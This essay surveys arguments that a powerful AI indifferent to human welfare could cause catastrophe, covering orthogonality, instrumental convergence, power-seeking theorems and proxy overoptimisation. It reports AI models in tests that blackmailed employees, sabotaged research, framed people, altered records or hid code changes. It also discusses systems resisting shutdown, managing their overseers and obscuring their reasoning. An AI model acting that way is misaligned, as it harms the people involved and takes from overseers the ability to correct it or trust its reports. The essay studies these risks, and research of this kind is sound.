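# Indifference of powerful optimising systems to human welfare as a source of catastrophic risk

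## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe without any hostility towards people. The system would give no weight to human welfare in whatever it pursued, and people would die or lose their control over the future as a result. The best-known statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on this problem. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that a human body consists of atoms the system could use for something else.

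Six years later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave a more technical version, with a general reason to expect the outcome Yudkowsky described. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, whose wish came true exactly as he had worded it.

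### Objectives, optimisers and proxies

An objective is a measure that people build, train or tell a system to raise, such as points in a game or clicks on a page. An optimiser, such as a chess program or a phone's route planner, is a system that searches for actions or outputs that score high on some objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers define the objective, the machine finds the means, and the engineers judge its intelligence by how well its actions can be expected to serve that objective.

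Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) proposes a way to measure how strong an optimiser is. If *p* is the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, the system's power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A system that lands in the best millionth of outcomes has therefore shown about 20 bits. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate this exactly outside small, formal problems. The definition is still useful because the ranking is a separate input, so the same 20 bits can go towards curing a disease or towards anything else that someone can rank.

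People can rarely write down everything they care about, so the objective is usually a proxy, a stand-in that is simpler or easier to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of schools that measure test scores when they care about education and governments that measure GDP when they care about welfare. An unmentioned feature is anything people value that the proxy does not measure.

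Suppose a haulage firm uses software to schedule its drivers, and the objective counts only parcels delivered per day. The software can assign each hour of a driver's day to driving or to rest. The first few changes it finds might be harmless, such as removing a pointless wait at the depot. But whenever replacing an hour of rest with driving would deliver more parcels, the software makes that change too. It keeps rest only to the extent that exhausted drivers would deliver fewer parcels. At some point, raising the parcel count further leaves the firm worse off by its own standards, which researchers call overoptimisation.

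Russell qualifies his remark with "often". Neth discusses a theorem that makes the remark exact for a model with limited resources, but the qualification matters outside such models. According to the post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the remark is probably true when a system pushes some quantity to an unusual value, and less obviously true when any plausible value will do. For example, a system asked for a normal number of parcels has less reason to take the last hour of sleep. But the post's title includes holding a quantity steady among the dangerous cases.

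### Indifference and hostility

A crew that pours the foundations of a house over an anthill kills the ants without wishing them harm. Nobody considered the ants when planning the house. A crew that hated ants would also destroy nests on land where nobody was building.

Indifference, in the sense that matters for the claim, means giving human welfare no weight of its own, for or against, when choosing actions. Hostility means aiming at human harm for its own sake. A line of algebra makes the difference plain. Suppose a system ranks its possible actions by

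score = objective + *w* × human welfare

Concern for people is a positive *w*, hostility is a negative one, and indifference is *w* = 0.

The words "of its own" matter because an indifferent system may still treat people well for as long as this serves its objective, just as the scheduling software leaves drivers some sleep. It may also harm people deliberately, as a means to something else. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe both possibilities in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A system that still needed human labour might keep to a bargain with people until it could do without them, and a system that needed to stay switched on to reach its goal would have a reason to get rid of anyone able to switch it off. Good behaviour is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system cares about people, and even intentional harm would not prove that it is hostile to them.

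A thermostat is indifferent to the price of gas in the sense meant here, because the price plays no part in the rule that switches the boiler on. Although indifference is an attitude in ordinary speech, the definition does not require a mind that knows about human suffering and doesn't care. Russell makes the same point about catastrophe, which he says does not depend on a machine becoming conscious and inventing objectives, since the dangerous objectives would be ones that people had put there. Yudkowsky adds in *Optimization* that calling a system "mechanical" does not protect anyone from the effects of its actions.

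Films have made hostile AI more familiar than indifferent AI. Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a conference at New York University where Yudkowsky said that an out-of-control AI would probably look less like the Terminator than like the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to do his chores. The broom keeps carrying water as instructed while the room floods.

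Human history offers loose precedents. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because they were inconvenient. Bengio and colleagues point to the species now disappearing because of human activity, though nobody set out to cause a mass extinction. So powerful actors can do enormous harm through indifference. These cases don't show whether an AI system would be indifferent.

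### Three steps that can fail separately

The claim is really a chain of three, and evidence for one link leaves the other two untested.

1. **A very capable system may lack concern for people.** The usual support for this is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Someone who thinks that enough intelligence brings moral insight, and that moral insight brings the motivation to act on it, will reject this step. The word "may" keeps it modest. The thesis denies that intelligence guarantees concern, and gives no probability that a particular system will turn out indifferent.
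2. **Optimisation sacrifices what the objective omits.** Mathematicians can study this with models and experimenters can test it on systems that already exist. It fails where the omitted feature costs nothing to keep, or where it rises and falls with the proxy. It may also fail if the system does not treat its objective as complete. Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and that would therefore tend to leave alone any part of the world whose value they did not know.
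3. **With enough power, the loss is catastrophic.** Catastrophic here means mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Scheduling software that omits rest produces tired drivers and some crashes. To get from there to a catastrophe, a system's actions would have to reach nearly everyone, and people would have to be unable to stop or reverse them.

A system might come to have that much power because people hand it over, or because it seeks power itself. The second possibility rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, a system can't make paperclips or cure diseases if someone has switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but doubts how useful it is for prediction,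 because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney argues that the idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney is also unsure how much weight the wider argument deserves, since it is unclear how hard it will be for developers to train such tendencies away.

Another objection to the last step is that the danger doesn't come from AI. Russell made his remark in a discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that kill people. Lanier argued that it would make no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because the damage comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and a society that worries about the algorithm is neglecting the drones. Lanier is right that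 an objective harms nobody until something acts on it, but a system does not need drones to act. Bengio and colleagues note that the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely, which suggests that a capable system could do a great deal with an internet connection and some willing or deceived humans. Lanier's example also involves teenagers and terrorists who want to kill people, whereas the indifference claim is about harm that nobody wants.

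People stop at different points along the chain. When the economist Bryan Caplan included AI among the disasters he thought unlikely, Yudkowsky replied with a list of statements and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) published the list, which begins with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. In a point-by-point reply, Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the rest of the first item was too full of jargon to judge. He could agree to that much and remain a sceptic, because much more would have to be true for a system that is not automatically nice to end the world.

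### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of the claim is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It first appears in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, would differ from earlier technology. A superintelligence's motives need not resemble human ones, so its only goal might be to make paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a serious mistake in designing a machine's goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

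Bostrom meant the example to show that designers cannot rely on intelligence to produce decent motives and that the choice of the first top-level goal matters enormously, not as a forecast. In the same passage he says that a superintelligence could just as easily have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel. The paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. The reference article *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips suit the example because hardly anyone would give a powerful AI this goal. The goal also lacks the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning a war, so readers can focus on the structure of the argument.

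The example illustrates all three steps at once, which makes it memorable but also a little misleading, because it assumes the indifference, the single-minded maximising and the overwhelming power. A thought experiment like this can show that the three are consistent with one another, but not how likely any of them is. That depends a good deal on how developers make AI systems.

### How developers train current models

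Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first train them on text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. The objective at this stage is accurate prediction, and human welfare is part of it only as one of the many subjects people write about.

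Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, comes next. The model answers a question, or works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools to complete a task. A scoring procedure gives the result a number, the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. In the textbook version the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

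where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards may come from human raters, often by way of a second model that predicts what raters would prefer. They may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Both are proxies. Raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and a program can pass its tests without doing what its user needs.

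A model trained this way does not necessarily pursue reward. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. The finished model might also search for high-scoring actions, or it might have learned a collection of habits that happened to score well in training. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In goal misspecification, the developers' objective omits or misstates what they meant. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct, but the model learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. Either could leave a system indifferent to people, and in the second case developers would not find the fault by checking the objective.

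### Why readability belongs to the subject

Rewards also commonly leave out whether people can follow how a system reached its result. Many current models produce a chain of thought, text that they write while working out an answer, and agents that work together send each other messages. If the reward depends only on the final result, plain English in this text is an unmentioned feature, like the drivers' rest. It may survive anyway, because the model learned from human writing and because clear steps help it get answers right. But if a private shorthand scores better, nothing in the reward favours keeping the English. Such a reward also doesn't discourage latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal numbers instead of in text, or emergent communication, the signals or conventions that AI systems develop among themselves without being given them. Systems can become hard to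 follow in all these ways without intending to hide anything.

The loss would matter because indifference is hard to detect from behaviour alone. While treating people well serves a system's objective, an indifferent system and a concerned one may choose the same actions and differ only in their reasoning. If the haulage software wrote out its reasoning and mentioned rest only as a cause of late parcels, a manager could find evidence of indifference there that was missing from the timetable. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, since a model's text need not match the computation that produced its answer. Unreadable reasoning also proves little by itself, since a chess program examines millions of positions that nobody reads and this harms no one.

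## Philosophical argument: does intelligence bring concern for people?

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not guarantee concern for people. Many people expect the opposite, that a mind far more intelligent than any human's would be wiser and so would care about others. If they are right, indifference should become less of a worry as AI systems improve. Bostrom (2012) explains the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* by asking readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. Almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent, such as an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

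Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Why reasoning about means does not settle ends

The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who learns that a bridge is about to collapse will stay off it if she wants to live, but the belief itself doesn't make her want to live.

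Decision theory makes the same division. A rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is the value the agent puts on that outcome. An agent that learns more about the world gets better estimates of P, but nothing in the formula makes it revise U. As with Yudkowsky's measure of optimising power, an engineer could replace U with a different function without changing how well the agent plans.

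*Arguing orthogonality, published form* uses examples like this to defend a narrower thesis. It begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build, and moves on to agents that are physically possible. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

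However, the formula assumes that knowledge and values are separate, so it cannot prove that they are separate in real minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete separation "highly unrealistic". Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair objection to using the formula to describe every mind, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings concern for people. Values shape a tiger's intelligence in this way, for example, but they don't include concern for the welfare of deer.

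### Possible, stable or likely

People use the thesis to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an intelligent mind without concern for people is possible. A stronger claim is that such a mind would keep its goals as it learned more and thought about them. A third, separate claim is that the training developers actually use would produce such a mind.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. A forecast of catastrophe also needs a claim about training, at least that there is a real chance it will produce a system indifferent to human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a "switcheroo" in which writers defend the theoretical possibility and then proceed as if they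 had shown something stronger, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Tarsney's more careful premise is that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

Goals that leave people out vastly outnumber goals that include them, but this doesn't show that indifference is likely rather than merely possible. Counting goals gives a probability only if developers pick them at random. Nearly every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, but nearly every page in a library makes sense because writers don't choose letters at random.

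Bostrom's one remark about likelihood is that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was plausible for a machine whose programmers write its goal into the code. It is much less obvious for a language model, which learns from human writing before developers train it with rewards.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover that it ought to care

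If there are moral facts, as there are facts about chemistry, a superintelligence would presumably be good at finding them and might then act on them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them.

The hope that intelligence brings concern for people requires several claims to be true, which the mathematician Häggström (2021) sets out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. There must be an objective morality, as moral realism holds. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what that morality is. Any such agent that knows it must also be compelled to follow it, a view philosophers call internalism. Philosophers dispute all of these claims, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

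Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if all of this held for fully rational agents, because by intelligence he means something less than full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, an AI might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral facts.

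This reply protects the possibility claim, but current language models do not seem to lack the relevant faculty, since they can explain what is wrong with blackmail. The question for them is whether understanding leads to action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from models that blackmailed an employee in a fictional test. The model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", called the matter an ethical grey area, and went ahead because the stakes were high. An internalist can answer that the model did not really know the act was wrong. That may be so, but it makes internalism less reassuring, because nobody could tell beforehand which systems had the kind of knowledge that motivates.

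Häggström doesn't claim to have refuted the objection. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a machine devoted to paperclips couldn't replace its goal with a worthier one. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible. He concludes that people should put a probability on the Tall Order and reduce their estimate of the risk accordingly. To use invented numbers, a person who gave each of the three doctrines a 60% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the combination about a 22% chance. Even if there were no danger when all three were true, 78% of the original risk would remain.

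Even if a superintelligence would obey an objective morality, it could still endanger people. One candidate for that morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong moral reasons to convert matter, including human bodies, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the superintelligence would convert the rest of the accessible universe.

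### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, but they deny that the two claims can be combined. The first claim concerns general intelligence, a greater degree of the intelligence humans have, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that somebody else has set.

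One might try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon answer that a chess program with only that kind of intelligence would never consider anything beyond the game. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its electricity supply and the people who control it, and a system that can do that should also be able to ask whether chess is worth all this. They give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk assume it could work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

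In reply, Häggström distinguishes between considering a proposition and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from thinking so. He applies the distinction to the proposition that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means what the Go program values, the proposition is false, because the number of games won stays the same. If it means something like pleasure minus suffering, the program may well accept the proposition and carry on, since it is not trying to affect pleasure or suffering. An agent needs some standard for judging a goal in order to reflect on it, and a program with one final goal has only that goal to judge by.

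This seems right for a system with a single, definite goal. People, however, have many conflicting goals. A father who abandons a chess game to look after his daughter cared about her before he started playing. Müller and Cannon's argument is therefore stronger for systems whose goals are as mixed as ours, and a model trained on human writing may be one of those. Reflection could strengthen such a system's concern for people or lead the system to abandon it.

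Although Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk, they also concede more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this is "perhaps" a catastrophic risk. Someone worried about indifference can use that concession without invoking superintelligence.

### Bargains that change a system's goals

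An agent has a reason to keep its final goals. An agent that wants to count sand, for example, will probably count more next year if it still has that goal. Bostrom therefore expects agents to resist changes to their goals in most circumstances, though *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that he supposes only that final goals "could be" stable and overwhelming. He also lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it.

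In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use that exception as a counterexample to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They do not dispute the weak version, which requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination.

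In one example, an AI wants Alice to treat it well and promises her a reward. Once she has done so, the AI would lose something by giving the reward and gain nothing. Alice foresees this, expects no reward and treats the AI badly. If the AI can visibly rewrite its goals so that it would hate to break its word, Alice can trust it, and the AI does better by the standard of its old goals. A more intelligent system would understand game theory better and spot more opportunities to gain by changing its goals, so its goals would come to depend on its intelligence.

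Intelligence could bring concern for people if it led an AI to change its own goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI that expects its programmers to switch it off. It changes its goals to give real weight to their wishes, and later to the flourishing of humanity, so that when it becomes strong enough to kill everyone it no longer wants to. This can happen only if the AI expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can observe at least in part. If people can't observe those goals, the AI does better by pretending to have changed. Miller and colleagues also grant that the thesis applies in full when one AI is by far the most powerful agent around.

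Bargaining could also remove an AI's concern for people. Miller and colleagues argue that in a fierce contest among evenly matched AIs, the survivors would give up almost everything they originally valued to influence one another. An AI that started out caring about people would be under the same pressure.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing a system's goal as a point that moves as the system reflects, until it comes to rest. The orthogonality thesis suggests that nearly any point can be a resting place, and the Moral Realism Tall Order suggests that there is exactly one. There might also be a moderate number, in which case developers would have to train the system to start with a goal close enough to a good resting place that it would settle there.

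### Models that learn from human writing

Language models learn from text by people who mostly care about other people, and developers then train them further to be helpful and harmless, so their goals are far from a random draw from all possible goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models "pretty well aligned". The writer would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want, though it would be a close call. However, the writer remains very worried about future models.

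Human writing also contains many stories about murderous machines. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think this helps to explain the blackmail. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and included no practice in acting through tools. They suggest that when the test made Claude an agent facing an ethical dilemma, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

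The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour through training. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, which was blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The rates below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged across these three types of test.

| Additional training | Rate of unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
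| Similar temptations, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |
| The advice data without a final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

Good reasons had a large effect, while examples of good behaviour had little by themselves. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

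A mere habit of refusing blackmail would probably not carry over from giving advice to taking action in this way, so the results are decent evidence that training can instil something broader. It is harder to say whether this is concern for people. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never blackmailed anyone in these tests. The researchers also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

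OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar attempt to shape a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the choice of documents made no substantial difference. The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction.

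Jack Lindsey's team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models. In December 2026, seven months after the company published *Teaching Claude Why*, he gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also report a case of poor generalisation. After training on situations like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Their better methods generalised well, at least on the tests they used. In later case studies, Anthropic noted substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and described newer failures, including agents that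 altered records or hid a code change.

Philosophical argument can show that a superintelligence with no concern for people is possible, and that developers would be unwise to rely on intelligence to produce that concern. It can also make it plausible that such a mind would be stable, though this depends on disputed moral philosophy and on how much power others keep. It cannot show how likely developers are to build one. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are relevant to that likelihood, but they come from much weaker systems than the ones the argument is about.

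## Philosophical argument: would an indifferent system destroy or spare people?

A very capable system with no concern for people, which the orthogonality thesis allows, might still leave everyone alone. Most people are indifferent to the pebbles on a distant beach and do them no harm. The argument that indifference would lead to harm therefore needs another premise, usually instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal calls for some of the same resources. If people live on those resources, a system with almost any goal could harm them by taking what they need.

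In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case that an indifferent system could endanger people. His opening example, quoted in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, Omohundro wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it win. Bostrom's 2012 paper on the orthogonality thesis lists similar means that would serve a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

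### How indifference could kill people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent system would take what people need to survive. Plants and animals store energy, and he recalls, though he says he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun has vastly more energy, but the system could use both sources, and it gains from harvesting the living world whenever that yields more energy than the harvesting uses.

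People might also die as a side effect of something unrelated to them. If the system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. Waste heat from industry could kill people much sooner. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry released a tenth of that amount as additional heat, say from nuclear fusion, the planet would warm by 6 or 7°C on a rough calculation. This would take 600 times the power people use now, but an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in a little over nine years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares at length, considers the by-products of rapid industrialisation a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

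Finally, a system might kill people to stop them interfering. Soares is thinking mainly of rival systems, since people who have just built one superintelligence could build another with a different goal, and the second might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever.

A system could stop people from interfering without killing them. Clark treats people's power to override a system as an obstacle to almost any goal the system might have. The system could reduce that obstacle by removing people, but also by complying with them, making itself indispensable or influencing their decisions. Its choice would depend on how much each option would itself set back its goal. Clark argues that even a system that valued human welfare, and so had no reason to kill anyone, could gain by managing the few people with authority over it. Everyone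 else might live comfortably but never regain control. The argument applies to a system that treats its goal as settled. A system unsure of its goal, like the machines Russell proposes, would have reason to let people correct it.

These routes also assume that the system takes every opportunity to score a little higher. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the consequence with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, they will fight over the energy. Grace objects that a system can push towards a goal without pursuing it so relentlessly. A thermostat doesn't acquire resources to pay for heating. A housekeeping robot that followed a huge number of if-then rules might tidy reliably without ever looking for new ways to make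 houses tidy. Some goals are also easy to satisfy, or concern only the near future.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that developers won't settle for easygoing systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn without any passion for chess, because fighting for pawns is part of what a strong search for wins produces. This is a good reason to expect persistent systems, but a weaker reason to expect systems that would try to take all the sunlight, since, as Grace points out, customers who can't specify exactly what they want have reason to avoid a product that pursues their instructions to extremes.

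### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves something close to the claim that most goals favour power, for a simplified kind of world. In a small example of my own, a machine chooses between a left door, behind which somebody switches it off for good, and a right door, behind which it can settle in either of two places, B or C. The machine maximises only its long-run average reward, so only its end state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six orders, and in four of them the highest reward is behind the right door.

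| Reward for being off | Reward at B | Reward at C | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The machine chooses the right door in four of the six cases, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. If there were 99 places behind the right door, it would choose that door in 99% of cases.

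The proof works by swapping rewards. In any case where the left door wins, exchanging the rewards for "off" and B makes the right door win. Every case that favours the left door is therefore matched by one that favours the right, so the left door cannot win in most cases. Turner and colleagues extend this result to any environment in which the long-run possibilities behind one choice contain a copy of those behind another, given some further conditions. They use "most reward functions" to mean most of the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states.

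They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it at a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from that state onwards. R is the reward for the state, which the agent can no longer affect, and E averages over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ*, the discount factor, approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the better of two such rewards averages 2/3.

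In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends in a single final state if a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that are very different from the game's score.

The theorem concerns perfectly optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of shuffling them. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the step that matters most for human survival. But in one of their examples, an agent crossing a room with a vase in it tends not to break the vase at once, because breaking it removes options. An agent that valued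 its options might spare people for the same reason, at least until it was sure it had no use for them.

### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow takes the ignorance about goals more literally by imagining a superintelligence named Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When Sia faces a single decision between two actions, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions are.

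With more actions, or a series of decisions, some biases appear. Sia leans towards actions with more certain results. Under random desires, an action with one known outcome might be very good or very bad, whereas a coin toss between two outcomes averages their values and is usually middling. The known outcome is therefore more often the best available choice, and also more often the worst. Gallow measures certainty by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for a known outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. The effect can be small. In his example with three actions, Sia's chances of picking each one are 38%, 33% and 29%.

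Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can choose between *a* and *b* later, but would choose *a* if its desires changed. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to a third, *a* with different desires. If Sia's desires are random, with the value of each outcome drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping them has a two in three chance of being best. Similar reasoning favours choices that lead to more choices. If Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, it should take the first only if it likes that prize best, which has a probability of one in ten.

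Bostrom's list also includes survival and resources, but Gallow finds no general bias towards either. To show that a preference for keeping options open differs from a preference for survival, he gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. More possible courses of action begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to pull it, despite the one-in-six chance of death.

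Gallow doesn't think these biases make human extinction likely. A world without people might contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions, and an attack on humanity could have very uncertain results. Even if a bias favoured killing people, it might not make that outcome probable. For example, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

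This is a strong objection to predicting catastrophe from ignorance alone, but it is less reassuring about systems that people build for a purpose. An agent with random desires, like Sia, values each complete course of events separately, so it may simply like playing roulette. A firm's objective usually has more structure. If delivering more parcels is always better, vans and fuel are nearly always useful. Gallow concludes that researchers need to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have.

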